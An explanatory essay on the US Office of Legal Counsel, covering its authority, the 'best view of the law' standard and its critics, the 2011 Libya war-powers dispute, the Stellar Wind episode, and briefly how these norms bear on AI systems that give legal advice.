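# Office of Legal Counsel norms of independent advice and binding opinions, and their use as rules for AI legal judgment

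## What the Office of Legal Counsel does

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is a small office in the US Department of Justice that gives legal advice to the president and executive agencies, under authority delegated by the attorney general. Its lawyers answer questions about what the Constitution and federal statutes allow the government to do, usually before it acts, and they do not try cases. By long practice, executive officials treat OLC's answers as settled. Many of these questions never reach a judge, and in those cases OLC's answer is usually final.

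### A dispute over fines

In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Defense Department disagreed about whether EPA could fine other federal agencies under the Clean Air Act. The act lets EPA fine "any person" who violates it up to $25,000 per day of violation, without first going to court. EPA believed this covered federal agencies, because a general section of the act defines "person" to include any agency or department of the United States. The Defense Department answered that this reading could put two agencies on opposite sides of a lawsuit, which would raise constitutional problems. It argued that Congress therefore had to authorize such fines expressly, and that a general definition was not express enough.

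Neither agency could sue to settle the dispute. OLC has consistently held that "lawsuits between two federal agencies are not generally justiciable", meaning that federal courts have no power to decide them. The Constitution confines those courts to actual controversies, and in a suit between two executive agencies the same person is, in effect, both plaintiff and defendant. (The word "generally" allows for exceptions. In 1974 the Supreme Court decided a special prosecutor's demand for President Nixon's tapes.) So the agencies took their dispute to OLC, which answered in July 1997 in *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies*.

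OLC agreed with the Defense Department that EPA could fine federal agencies only if Congress had clearly authorized it, but concluded, in EPA's favor, that Congress had. Congress added federal agencies to the Clean Air Act's definition of "person" in 1977, and the House committee explained that it wanted EPA to be able to use its enforcement powers against federal violators. On the constitutional objection, OLC relied on an opinion that the Justice Department (1989) had given the Air Force about fines from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One agency may fine another as long as the president keeps the chance to review the matter, and nothing in the Clean Air Act removed that chance. An agency facing a fine could ask for a hearing, consult the head of EPA, or take the dispute to the attorney general or the president. The act permitted lawsuits but did not require them, and the attorney general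 could prevent agencies from filing them.

This reasoning does not always allow agencies to fine each other. In 1994 OLC had applied the same test to the Fair Housing Act, found no express statement there, and concluded that the housing department could not bring enforcement proceedings against other executive agencies. EPA won again in a similar dispute with the Defense Department over underground storage tanks, which the Justice Department addressed in *EPA Assessment of Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (2000).

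### Where the authority comes from

The Office of Legal Counsel traces this work to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which required the attorney general to give legal opinions to the president and the heads of departments. The duty is now set out in three sections of Title 28 of the U.S. Code. Section 511 requires the attorney general to advise the president on questions of law when the president asks. Section 512 lets the head of an executive department require the attorney general's opinion on legal questions that come up in running the department. Section 513 requires the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to send the attorney general any legal question that comes up in running their departments and that a statute does not assign to another officer.

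None of the three sections mentions OLC. The office gets its advisory role through section 510, which lets the attorney general delegate any of his or her functions to another officer of the Justice Department. A regulation, section 0.25 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), assigns the advisory work to the assistant attorney general in charge of OLC. A future attorney general could rewrite that regulation.

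OLC's authority to resolve disputes between agencies also rests on Executive Order 12146, which President Carter issued in 1979. The order calls on agency heads who serve at the president's pleasure to submit their legal disputes with one another to the attorney general, who has also delegated that job to OLC. Agencies have sometimes resisted. The Navy asked OLC whether the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which hears discrimination complaints from federal employees, could make agencies pay attorney's fees for disobeying its administrative judges. EEOC objected that the question was not appropriate for OLC to resolve. In *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Authority to Impose Monetary Sanctions* (2003), OLC replied that the order covers questions about whether an agency has exceeded its own powers, and it ruled for the Navy.

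Sections 511 to 513 require the attorney general to answer, but they do not require the person who asked to follow the answer. The practice of following it has a separate and more complicated history. The EEOC, for example, continued to claim the power to impose monetary sanctions on federal agencies for two decades, until its acting chair told staff to stop in *Ending Unauthorized Monetary Sanctions Against Federal Agencies* (Lucas, 2025).

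### The people and the chain of advice

An assistant attorney general, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, runs the office. T. Elliot Gaiser held the post in November 2026, when President Trump had just moved to nominate him for a judgeship, according to Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memos threaten to turn Trump's court pick into a 'self-own'* (2026). The military-law specialists Fidell and Lepper opposed the choice in *On the Gaiser Nomination* (2026). They regard Gaiser as the main source of legal advice justifying the Iran war and the administration's strikes on boats.

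The office's published chart, which dates from 2012, shows a principal deputy and four other deputies, each with a legal staff, under the assistant attorney general. The staff lawyers are called attorney-advisers. Many are career employees who stay when a new president takes office, while the office's leaders generally leave with the president who chose them.

The office is small for what it does. The Justice Department's budget summary for fiscal year 2027 lists 47 positions for the office, 39 of them for attorneys, and a budget of about $12 million. In 2025 it had 36 positions, 30 of them for attorneys, but department budget tables show actual staffing of only 26 full-time equivalents that year, compared with 1,130 in the Civil Division. The executive branch as a whole employs more than 20,000 lawyers.

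The essay *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* (February 2025) describes how OLC usually gets its authority. The Constitution charges the president with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, which requires interpreting them, so the president's interpretations bind the executive branch. But presidents are busy and often not lawyers, so they leave the job to the attorney general, who leaves most of it to OLC. Agency lawyers handle everyday questions themselves but, with small complications, must follow the Justice Department where it has taken a position. The president can overrule the department but rarely does. Little of this arrangement is fixed. Some presidents have made OLC the center of legal decision-making, while others have preferred a committee of lawyers under the White House Counsel.

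Other government lawyers do work that is easy to confuse with OLC's. The White House Counsel, a regular client of OLC, advises the president from inside the White House, with much less capacity for long legal research and much closer contact with the president's political aims. An agency's general counsel knows that agency's statutes best, but answers to its head and has no power to settle a dispute with another agency. The Solicitor General represents the United States before the Supreme Court as an advocate, facing an opponent and judges who decide between them.

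OLC's written opinions look much like judicial ones, with facts, arguments, precedents and a holding, and lawyers often describe the office as a kind of court inside the executive branch. But a court's ruling binds the government even if the president disagrees, while courts are not bound by OLC opinions and owe them no deference, as lawyers advising employers point out in *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. Private people can also bring a case to court, but OLC may not advise them, even when its answer will decide how much money they get.

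### What the office produces

A formal opinion is a signed memorandum that answers an official's legal question. Requests come from the White House Counsel, agencies and other parts of the Justice Department. The Office of Legal Counsel says these requests typically concern particularly complex and important questions, or questions on which two or more agencies disagree.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Use of the Collateral Source Rule* (2024) is a fairly typical opinion. EEOC had found that the Agriculture Department unlawfully refused to accommodate an employee's disability, and had decided that she could recover her medical expenses even if her health insurance had already paid them. The department thought this went beyond what Congress had authorized, and its general counsel asked OLC for an opinion in June 2023. OLC heard from both agencies,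 the board that handles federal employment appeals and two other parts of the Justice Department. It did not list the employee among those it heard from. Fourteen months after the request, OLC issued a nineteen-page memorandum rejecting the department's position.

Most officials cannot wait fourteen months for a signed opinion. Informal advice is anything short of one, such as an email, a phone call or a comment in a meeting. It leaves less of a record and outsiders seldom see it, but the executive branch can also treat an oral or emailed answer from OLC as settling a question. Lawyers call any advice with that effect controlling advice, and Clarke and Epps (2025) describe a "spectrum" of it in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*. In the regulation, "formal opinions" are the attorney general's own, and OLC gives the agencies "informal opinions and legal advice". Lawyers now commonly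 use "formal opinion" for OLC's signed memoranda as well.

OLC also reviews every proposed executive order for "form and legality", along with substantive presidential proclamations and the attorney general's orders. It comments on whether pending bills are constitutional and advises officials on how to respond to investigations by Congress. Under the regulation, it also has miscellaneous duties, such as approving certain blind trusts.

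OLC's review of executive orders seems to have weakened in early 2025. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* cites the uneven quality of the orders, and one on birthright citizenship that contradicted an earlier OLC opinion, as good evidence that the office was not playing its usual role. Clarke and Epps point to a *New York Times* report from that April that supports the same conclusion. OLC later became more involved, at least in its opinion work. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2026 that OLC had affirmed some of the administration's most controversial actions, and that courts had later struck some of them down (quoted in Political Wire, *Small Justice Office Approves Trump's Power Grabs*, 2026).

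### Why judges often do not reach these questions

Most of what the executive branch does is not subject to judicial review. Disputes between agencies are the clearest example. A federal court will hear a lawsuit only from someone concretely injured by the action they are challenging, and many government decisions injure nobody in that sense, or injure everybody a little. Sometimes the people affected do not know enough to sue. Much of OLC's national security work is secret, and the office can take years to publish even an ordinary opinion. For example, it signed an opinion on the Treasury's cash balance and the debt limit in July 2021 and published it in April 2024. And if an official drops a plan because OLC says it is unlawful, there is nothing left to sue over, so a court will probably never decide whether OLC was too strict.

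Clarke and Epps offer some examples. OLC opinions on religion from 2019 and 2021, one of them about seasonal decorations in federal buildings, still bind the executive branch and have drawn little attention from the courts. Even a lawsuit does not always lead a court to review an OLC opinion. In 2014, OLC advised on President Obama's plan to defer the deportation of large groups of immigrants. Texas sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against the plan without directly addressing the OLC opinion. The Supreme Court then split four to four, which left that ruling in place without resolving the dispute itself. A later attorney general withdrew the opinion.

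When a court does rule on the question, the ruling can come many years after OLC's opinion. OLC decided in 2003 that EEOC could not impose monetary sanctions on other agencies. Lucas could name only one federal appeals court that had squarely addressed the point by 2025, and that court agreed with OLC in 2021. For the eighteen years in between, the government had to act on one view or another without knowing how an appeals court would rule.

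### The norms

How OLC's lawyers work matters a great deal when nobody will check their answers. Five norms are supposed to govern OLC's work. Its lawyers should state the best view of the law, meaning what they think it requires, rather than the most helpful position they could defend. They should reach that view independently of what the president or the agency wants to hear. They should follow written rules for preparing an opinion, and they should respect the office's past opinions, even some they might have decided differently. The fifth norm applies to agencies, which should treat OLC's conclusion as binding unless OLC, the attorney general, the president or a court displaces it.

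People who design AI systems for government have begun to look at these norms because they face similar choices. They must decide whether a system that advises officials on the law should report the strongest reading of a statute or the most useful defensible one, and whose interpretation it should accept as final. The same choices arise for an AI agent that must judge whether an action its user has ordered is lawful, perhaps with no court ruling to follow and no time to get one. OLC's lawyers have worked under those conditions for decades and have left a long written record of how they did it and where they disagreed.

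## The "best view of the law" standard

The best-known statement of the best-view standard is *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004), which nineteen former OLC lawyers wrote in response to the office's 2002 memo on interrogation. They asked OLC to give "an accurate and honest appraisal of applicable law", even if that kept the administration from doing what it wanted. They argued that a lawyer who writes the best defense of an action he or she believes is unlawful withholds information the president needs and misleads him about whether he may act.

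OLC adopted very similar wording in July 2010, when David Barron, one of the nineteen, was its acting head. OLC's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), or 2010 memo, requires advice based on the office's "best understanding of what the law requires". Barron contrasted this with "an advocate's defense" of whatever an agency or the administration proposes. The memo was still on OLC's website in November 2025.

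The standard is fairly new as a written rule. In *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"* (2018), Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, credits the first full account to Randolph Moss, President Clinton's last head of OLC, who published it in a law review in 2000. Earlier attorneys general had written less about the question and did not agree. Robert Jackson, who served Franklin Roosevelt, thought a president deserved the benefit of a reasonable doubt about the law. Griffin Bell, who served Jimmy Carter after Watergate, described a duty to define the limits of executive action neutrally.

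### Advocates, reasonable arguments and judges

An advocate works differently. When someone challenges an act of Congress in court, the Justice Department will normally defend the act as long as it can make a reasonable argument, even if its own lawyers think the other side has the better reading. The other side will attack a weak argument, and a judge will decide. OLC's lawyers sometimes help with these cases, and the 2004 Principles allow this provided everyone involved knows that the lawyers are helping to argue a case, not telling officials what they may do.

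The reasonableness standard is a closer rival, because it is also a rule for advisers. It lets a lawyer approve an action in advance if a respectable legal argument supports it, even if the lawyer finds another reading stronger. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer 2018) recounts an example from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Britain's attorney general advised Tony Blair that it would be safer to get a second United Nations resolution, but that there was a reasonable case for going to war without one. The armed forces and the civil service worried that their people could be held liable, and wanted a yes or a no. The attorney general decided that they deserved more than "a reasonable case", and he presented the argument for war as the better view. His original advice already met the reasonableness standard, but the best-view standard would have required him to decide from the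 start which reading he believed. The official inquiry into the war declined to say whether reasonableness was the right test.

OLC's role also differs from a judge's. The standard is in one respect stricter than judicial review, because courts often defer to the president on national security or refuse to hear the case. The former OLC lawyers warned against calling an action lawful because it is "likely to escape judicial condemnation". A judge who finds a plan unlawful can stop there, but OLC should look for a lawful way to reach the same goal. Moss wanted executive lawyers to interpret the law neutrally and as seriously as a court does. But he dismissed as "a caricature" the idea of a lawyer who ignores the client's goals, as DeRosa (2018) points out in *National Security Lawyering*.

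### Whose best view?

Barron qualified this standard in the 2010 memo. OLC's analysis may reflect the executive branch's "institutional traditions and competencies" and the office's job of "facilitating" the president's objectives, consistent with the law.

Some of this help comes after the legal answer. OLC decides that a plan is unlawful and then suggests a different plan. This is the memo's own example of facilitating, and it leaves the answer alone. But executive traditions can also affect the answer itself. Under the 2010 memo, OLC's lawyers ordinarily give great weight to past opinions of the office and of attorneys general, which courts often ignore. Suppose that OLC has read a statute in the president's favor for thirty years, that Congress has always objected, and that no court has ruled. A judge who came to the statute fresh might side with Congress. An OLC lawyer could honestly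 side with the president, because the lawyer counts thirty years of opinions as evidence of what the law is. (What OLC should do when it thinks the old opinions were wrong is a separate problem.)

The standard therefore calls for the best view from inside the executive branch. Its defenders mostly accept this. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who supports the standard, has written that OLC's view is "not the best view in any decontextualized sense". Goldsmith notes that the memo calls for OLC's own best understanding, which may be an implicit admission that other people will have a different one. This is still stricter than the reasonableness standard, because the lawyer has to choose the reading he or she finds strongest after giving executive sources their extra weight. That weight matters most when the president and Congress disagree, because it then favors the president. In *Weaponizing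 the Office of Legal Counsel*, Berman (2021) argues that OLC arms the executive branch in these conflicts, despite its reputation as a neutral arbiter.

The nineteen former OLC lawyers also wanted the office's analysis to reflect "the views of the President who currently holds office", a phrase that Barron left out in 2010. Moss had argued that voters may choose a president partly for his view of the law, so that view should have some influence (quoted in Fonzone and Remus 2018, *What About When the Best View Is The Best View?*). But a president who asks OLC whether he may do something learns less from the answer if his own opinion went into it.

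### The argument for the standard

The case for the standard runs roughly as follows.

1. The president must obey the law as it is, and not just some version of it that a lawyer could defend.
2. OLC often has the last word on what the law is, because no court will review its answer.
3. A lawyer who argues for a client, with no opponent and no judge, will tend to err in the client's favor.
4. OLC should therefore tell the president what it thinks the law requires.

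The claim about the president's duty rests on the Constitution, which requires presidents to take care that the laws be "faithfully executed" and to swear that they will execute their office faithfully. Moss emphasized the word "faithfully" and argued that a president who executes the law only in a "reasonable or colorable manner" does not meet that standard. DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, notes that a company's lawyers can lay out several options, explain the risk that a court would reject each one, and let the company decide how much risk to take. She thinks a president cannot treat the law this way, because he is responsible for carrying it out.

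Morrison doubts that the Constitution requires the best-view standard. He argues that a president can keep his oath while pursuing a policy he considers constitutionally defensible, even if he has not decided that it fits his best view of the law. On this account, the standard is a valuable tradition that the executive branch could have set up differently.

An older objection is that hard legal questions may have no right answers at all. Moss replied that the best view is the reading that makes the most coherent sense of the relevant principles and precedents. Judges have to find such a reading in hard cases, and he saw no reason why executive lawyers could not do the same. This is a decent answer to the claim that all readings are equally good, but it works less well when lawyers disagree about which materials count. In its 2005 memo, the Office of Legal Counsel told its lawyers to focus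 "principally" on the Constitution's text and original meaning. The 2010 memo listed structure, purpose and precedent alongside them. Careful lawyers following different memos could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the best view of the same clause.

The claim that OLC often has the last word is strongest in national security. DeRosa cites *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, in which lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared it exposed their conversations with clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional, because the challengers could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. DeRosa also cites a suit by the owner of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant after the United States bombed the plant and linked him to terrorists. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim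 because the court would have had to rule on whether the strike was a mistake.

Inside the executive branch, though, OLC's position is less secure. Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, argues that a court-like OLC issuing formal, binding opinions had only a "brief heyday", and that a looser mix of lawyers, policymakers and political leaders has become more prominent since. If she is right, the duty still applies, but to whoever gives the president the advice he acts on, because that person becomes the last lawyer to check it.

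One client's experience gives some support to the worry about advocates. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, remarked in 2011 that in his experience lawyers had never failed to supply a rationale for a policy its author thought was in the national interest. An opponent would test such rationales in court, but perhaps nobody will in a secret meeting before a military operation. Asking for the best view of the law can change the question from whether an argument is available to whether it is right. That doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a lawyer who wants a policy to succeed may come to believe that the helpful reading is the best one.

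Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that OLC should tell the president its best view, not that he has to follow it.

### Libya, 2011

President Obama ordered air strikes on Libya on March 19, 2011, without authorization from Congress. Caroline Krass, then OLC's acting head, defended that decision in a formal opinion dated April 1. She concluded that a president may use force without Congress if doing so serves important national interests and does not amount to "war" in the constitutional sense.

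The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to stop using American forces in "hostilities" 60 days after notifying Congress, unless Congress authorizes the operation. For Libya, that period ended on May 20. OLC had advised in 1980 that Congress may generally impose a 60-day limit of this kind. Commentators cited that opinion so often during the Libya debate that the law blogger JB (2011) posted a free copy in *The 1980 OLC Opinion on the Constitutionality of the War Powers Resolution*. The opinion made it difficult for the president to argue that the limit was unconstitutional, so the dispute centered on the meaning of "hostilities", which the resolution does not define.

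On the more natural reading, bombing another country's army counts as "hostilities." American strikes were killing Libyan forces and hastened Muammar Gaddafi's fall and death. The competing reading started from Congress's worry in 1973 about another Vietnam. The Libya operation was limited and put few American troops in danger, and nobody expected it to become a quagmire, so on this reading it was not the kind of fighting Congress meant.

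Robert Bauer, then White House Counsel, warned Obama around May 10 that the deadline was a "looming" problem. Goldsmith's account of the debate that followed draws on a book by the reporter Charlie Savage and on correspondence with Bauer. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, implied that the use of force could not lawfully continue after May 20. He thought the administration would have a stronger argument if it stopped the air strikes and limited itself to refueling and surveillance. Krass appeared to agree, as did the National Security Council's top lawyer and the junior State Department lawyer working on the issue. Eric Holder, the attorney general, joined the discussion late and backed OLC. Withdrawing American weapons would expose NATO aircraft to more risk.

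Bauer and his staff worked out the narrower reading of "hostilities" with Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Savage's sources were not sure how Bauer described it to Obama, but he may have called it "legally available", "available" or "credible". Bauer later told Goldsmith that he considered the reading reasonable. Obama, himself a lawyer, sided with Bauer and Koh, and the air strikes continued past the deadline.

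The public learned about the split a month later, when Savage reported it in the *New York Times*, citing officials familiar with the internal deliberations. The Atlantic Council's *Obama rejects views of 2 top lawyers in Constitutional debate over Libya* reproduces the opening of that report. Goldsmith (2011) then discussed the split on June 17 in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*. On June 28, in *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the president was acting lawfully and that this position was "carefully limited" to the facts of the operation.

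OLC seems to have met the standard. It gave an unwelcome answer, though informally, and the president heard it and chose another. It is harder to say whether he complied with the law. Goldsmith, who had defended the start of the operation, thought the resolution's text, structure and history plainly showed that the strikes were hostilities, but he wrote at the time that there was "no clear legal answer".

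The 60-day limit came up again in 2025, over American strikes on boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. This time the head of OLC, Gaiser, defended the operation. Truthout reported that he told a small group of lawmakers the administration did not have to follow the resolution, a claim that outside experts called patently false. Common Dreams's report on his remarks recalled the 2011 bombing of Libya. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues that the strikes would violate the resolution once the 60 days ran out.

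### Bauer's critique and the replies

Bauer, who had worked at the center of the Libya dispute, attacks the best-view standard at length in a 2018 article. He limits his criticism to national security crises and would keep the standard for most of OLC's work. In a crisis, he argues, lawyers should be free to offer any reasonable reading of the law in good faith, as long as the administration publicly discloses its legal position and the lawyers who produced it. He would usually put the White House Counsel in charge, with OLC as one of several advisers.

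Part of Bauer's case is historical. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson approved Roosevelt's deal to give Britain destroyers in exchange for military bases. Later scholars found Jackson's reading of the statutes unconvincing, and one concluded that he was wrong on the law but deserved praise anyway. In 1962, after President Kennedy had already decided that he had to act, State Department lawyers used a regional defense treaty to justify his naval quarantine of Cuba. Bauer thinks critics have judged these lawyers leniently because the policies turned out well. He also interviewed senior national security lawyers, who tended to describe their limits in personal terms, such as what they could "live with" or say with a "straight face".

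Bauer also doubts that the idea of a best view is fully coherent. When good lawyers disagree, he argues, the view that counts as best is the one OLC has adopted. Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon adviser, compared bad legal advice to calling a tennis ball in when you know it was out. Bauer answers that the lines on a tennis court are fixed, whereas lawyers mostly argue about where the line is.

A claim to have the best view can also hide a judgment about policy. Bauer's example is a later debate between Koh and Dawn Johnsen, a former acting head of OLC and one of the nineteen, about an exception to the War Powers Resolution for humanitarian interventions. Johnsen argued that Congress wanted to be involved in any long use of force, but she also called Koh's approach "bad policy". She argued that foreign deaths should count in defining "hostilities", partly because all human lives have moral value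 and partly because America's reputation depends on it. These may be good reasons, but Bauer argues that they are largely about policy, and that a lawyer who weighed them differently could have reached a different best view.

Goldsmith agrees that the law is often indeterminate and that lawyers have rarely, if ever, followed the best-view standard in a real crisis. But he objects that past practice is little evidence of what they ought to do. Most of the advice Bauer has in mind will never reach a court, so nobody will correct a reading that is merely reasonable. And Bauer never explains how a president obeys the law by following one reading when, by hypothesis, there are better ones.

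Goldsmith also argues that the complaint about vagueness applies to a reasonableness standard. Lawyers disagree about what is reasonable at least as much as about what is best. Bauer thought the Libya theory was reasonable, for example, while Goldsmith thought it had "serious weaknesses". "Crisis" is no clearer a term, since Libya did not threaten the United States, and by May the fear of a massacre that had prompted the intervention had eased. If lawyers under pressure stretch legal limits, as Bauer says they do, they will stretch these too. With a higher standard, an ordinary lapse is at least less likely to produce an indefensible opinion. Goldsmith doubts that publicity would be enough of a check, since much of this advice is classified and none of the administrations Bauer studied was candid about how it had decided. He admits that his own position is somewhere between the two standards.

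DeRosa defends the standard as a "regulative ideal", a goal that people cannot fully reach but can still measure their work against. She concedes that lawyers can rarely be certain they have found the right answer, but the aim still reminds them that they are there as lawyers, not as additional policy advisers. She argues that the standard stops working if lawyers can drop it whenever things feel urgent, because most things in national security feel urgent.

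Fonzone and Remus, who both worked as lawyers in Obama's White House, agree with Bauer that a president may choose a legally available option that is not the best view of the law, and they know of nobody who thinks otherwise. But they reject the suggestion that lawyers should avoid working out the best view in case it limits the president's choices. A president who adopts an aggressive reading risks intervention by a court, resistance from Congress or allies, a damaging precedent, and the loss of credibility that he will need later. He cannot weigh those risks unless someone tells him how aggressive the reading is. Keeping the best view from him would also do little to protect him, because Congress, scholars and the public will form their own.

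Fonzone and Remus also question Bauer's choice of examples, because two famous successes may not be typical. They would add President Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, which OLC defended, and the mining of Nicaragua's harbor, which led to a setback at the International Court of Justice. The cases where lawyers quietly talked a president out of something foolish are the least likely to become public.

Their distinction narrows the dispute considerably. Bauer has good arguments against making a president act on OLC's best view in an emergency, but much weaker ones against telling the president that view. Obama's lawyers did tell him OLC's view in May 2011.

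### Ten close questions

No court decided what "hostilities" meant in Libya, so the episode cannot show which standard produces fewer mistakes. To see the trade-off, suppose officials ask OLC about ten planned actions and follow its advice. In each case, one reading of the law forbids the action and another permits it. The restrictive reading is 60 percent likely to be right, but the permissive one is respectable.

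| Adviser | Actions allowed | Lawful actions wrongly stopped | Unlawful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best view | 0 | about 4 | 0 |
| Reasonableness | 10 | 0 | about 6 |

The best-view adviser picks the stronger reading on all ten questions and so blocks all ten actions, including, on average, about four that were lawful. The reasonableness adviser allows all ten because it finds a respectable argument for each, and on average about six of them were unlawful. If the questions are independent, there is about a one-in-six chance that the permissive reading is right on six or more of them, in which case the best-view adviser makes more mistakes than the reasonableness adviser.

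Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad, and they may not be. Let *S* be the harm from stopping a lawful action and *U* the harm from allowing an unlawful one. The best-view adviser's mistakes do about 4*S* of harm and the reasonableness adviser's about 6*U*, so the best view does better as long as *S* is less than one and a half times *U*. Bauer in effect argues that *S* is sometimes enormous in a crisis, as it might have been if Jackson had blocked the destroyers in 1940 and Britain had fallen. But the same arithmetic can justify more caution than the best-view standard does. If allowing an unlawful action is three times as bad as stopping a lawful one, OLC should block anything with more than a 25 percent chance of being unlawful. Moss would reject the whole calculation, because he thought that adopting a less persuasive reading to help a policy was "fundamentally inconsistent with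 the concept of law itself".

The example also leaves out how people respond. Officials may revise a blocked plan to make it lawful, as Obama could have done with the Libya operation by limiting it to refueling and surveillance. Officials who know that any respectable argument will suffice may propose bolder plans, so the restrictive reading might be 80 percent likely to be right in the next ten cases. The president also need not follow his adviser every time. Under Fonzone and Remus's approach, OLC would report its best view along with the strongest alternative, and he would choose. If he went ahead with only the three actions he considered most urgent, he would on average allow about two unlawful actions and give up about three lawful ones.

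The 60 percent figure is an assumption, and using it also assumes that each question has a right answer for the adviser to estimate. Bauer thinks some of the hardest questions have no best view. If so, an adviser could not make this kind of mistake on them.

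## What independence means for an office that serves the president

The best-view standard assumes that OLC's lawyers can give the president an answer he dislikes. People usually call this independence, but the word covers several different things. A lawyer has independence of judgment if nobody dictates the answer. Independence of position means that nobody can easily remove the lawyer for giving it. Independence of access means that officials actually ask for the lawyer's view before they act. (This last use of the word is slightly odd, but an adviser whom the president can simply skip depends on him for all of his or her influence.)

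A federal judge has independence of judgment, the president cannot fire her, and people he has injured can bring her a case without his consent. OLC's written norms secure only independence of judgment. The 2004 Principles and the 2010 memo set out how the office's lawyers should reach an answer, but they do not limit the president's power to remove the head of the office, and they cannot make him ask for its advice. The 2004 Principles, written by nineteen former OLC lawyers, recommend that the office stay on good terms with the White House Counsel and its other clients so that officials will consult it before acting. Good relations may help OLC gain access, but they do not give it a right to be consulted. Executive orders come closest to an exception because the Justice Department lists reviewing all of them among OLC's duties, though OLC can review only those the White House sends.

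### A lawyer who can be fired and a lawyer nobody asks

Suppose a president wants to read some Americans' email without a warrant. He asks his legal adviser, who tells him she thinks the plan is illegal, knowing that he can fire her tomorrow. A lawyer down the hall who has lifetime tenure would agree with her, but nobody asks him, and he learns about the plan from a newspaper.

Both lawyers have independent judgment, but only the adviser affects this decision. The president now has her answer, and although he can replace her with someone more agreeable, that takes time, and people may ask why she left. Tenure would have added little on the day she gave her advice. It matters more for later decisions, because if she is dismissed, her successor will remember it. After enough dismissals, the office may contain only people who already agree with the president, so nobody will need to pressure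 them.

The White House does not always consult OLC, or any lawyer, before it acts, and examples are easy to find. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman met his senior advisers to decide how to respond. Fonzone and Remus note that accounts of the meeting do not mention any practicing lawyers. In *Lost Inside the Beltway* (2011), Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, gives an example from the Clinton years. The White House Counsel, not OLC, decided that conflict-of-interest rules and a statute on advisory committees allowed Hillary Clinton to lead closed strategy sessions on health care. Morrison, who had worked in Obama's White House Counsel's office, pointed out that President Clinton had not yet put his own people in charge of OLC. Ackerman replied that the career lawyers were still there and were the best people to give an impartial view.

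Lawyers inside the office can also lack access. Martin Lederman was a lawyer at OLC in 2002 when it approved harsh interrogation methods in an opinion now known as the torture memo. He later wrote that he did not know the opinion existed until people were debating it publicly.

OLC's staff used to hold more independent positions than they do now. According to Ackerman, until President Carter changed the practice, only the head of the office and one deputy were political appointees, and the rest were long-serving government lawyers. By 2011, political appointees generally held all the leading posts, and most attorney-advisers left within two or three years. Morrison relies heavily on the office's traditions to restrain presidents, but Ackerman asks who will maintain them when only two or three senior career lawyers stay long enough to master them.

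### What counts as dictating an answer

Independence of judgment is harder to define than it looks, because the president's lawyers talk to OLC all the time. When Elena Kagan worked in Clinton's White House Counsel's office, she made long telephone calls to Walter Dellinger, then head of OLC, to try to change his mind about legal issues. Agencies with a dispute before OLC usually have to argue in writing, but the White House does not. Ackerman asks why, if Kagan could do this, a future David Addington could not browbeat OLC into extreme positions. (Addington was Vice President Cheney's counsel and a leading figure in the Bush administration's legal decisions on terrorism.)

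In *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, Morrison (2011) defends the White House Counsel's part in this. The Counsel's office has typically supervised most contacts between the White House and the Justice Department, partly to protect the department from political pressure. Without it, the president's political staff would contact the department directly.

Dellinger remained free to say no, so a call like Kagan's does not violate independence of judgment. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lawyer changed an opinion because of a good argument or because of pressure. If the arguments were made in writing, someone could later check whether they were good.

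Ackerman also criticizes Morrison for accepting that a president may favor some methods of interpreting the Constitution over others. If a president may do this, Ackerman argues, he could instruct OLC to adopt the approach of John Yoo, the torture memo's main author, and OLC's lawyers would have no principled ground for refusing. One possible answer is that the instruction's legitimacy depends on when the president chooses the method and how general it is. A president who tells OLC to follow the Constitution's original meaning on every question will sometimes get answers he dislikes, but if he picks the method after learning which one would allow his plan, he is dictating the answer. Ackerman's worry still applies to a method such as reading presidential power as broadly as possible, because it will almost never lead OLC to decide against the president.

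### Stellar Wind, March 2004

OLC's best-known refusal concerned Stellar Wind, a secret National Security Agency program that collected communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks. OLC had approved warrantless surveillance in that period, but Goldsmith, who took over the office in October 2003, concluded that part of the program was illegal.

The program needed regular renewal, and each time the White House wanted the attorney general to certify that it was lawful. In March 2004 John Ashcroft, the attorney general, was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Goldsmith, Comey and Ashcroft all refused to support the certification. President Bush renewed the program anyway, with his White House Counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. According to Morrison, almost the entire leadership of the Justice Department was then apparently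 prepared to resign. The White House backed down only at that point, and accepted the changes that the department's lawyers thought the law required.

These officials had independent judgment, and they had access because the White House wanted their signature. They had no independence of position, because Bush could have fired any of them. But they could all resign at once, which in an election year would have shown Congress and the public that something was badly wrong. The threat worked in 2004, but it is a poor substitute for job security. It requires many officials to agree that one legal question is worth risking their careers, and it works only on a president who minds the publicity.

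Goldsmith resigned after nine months, by his own account because important people in the administration had come to doubt his fortitude and reliability. He had also withdrawn the torture memo, which OLC replaced late in 2004 with a more modest opinion. Ackerman stresses that the new opinion still treated waterboarding as legal.

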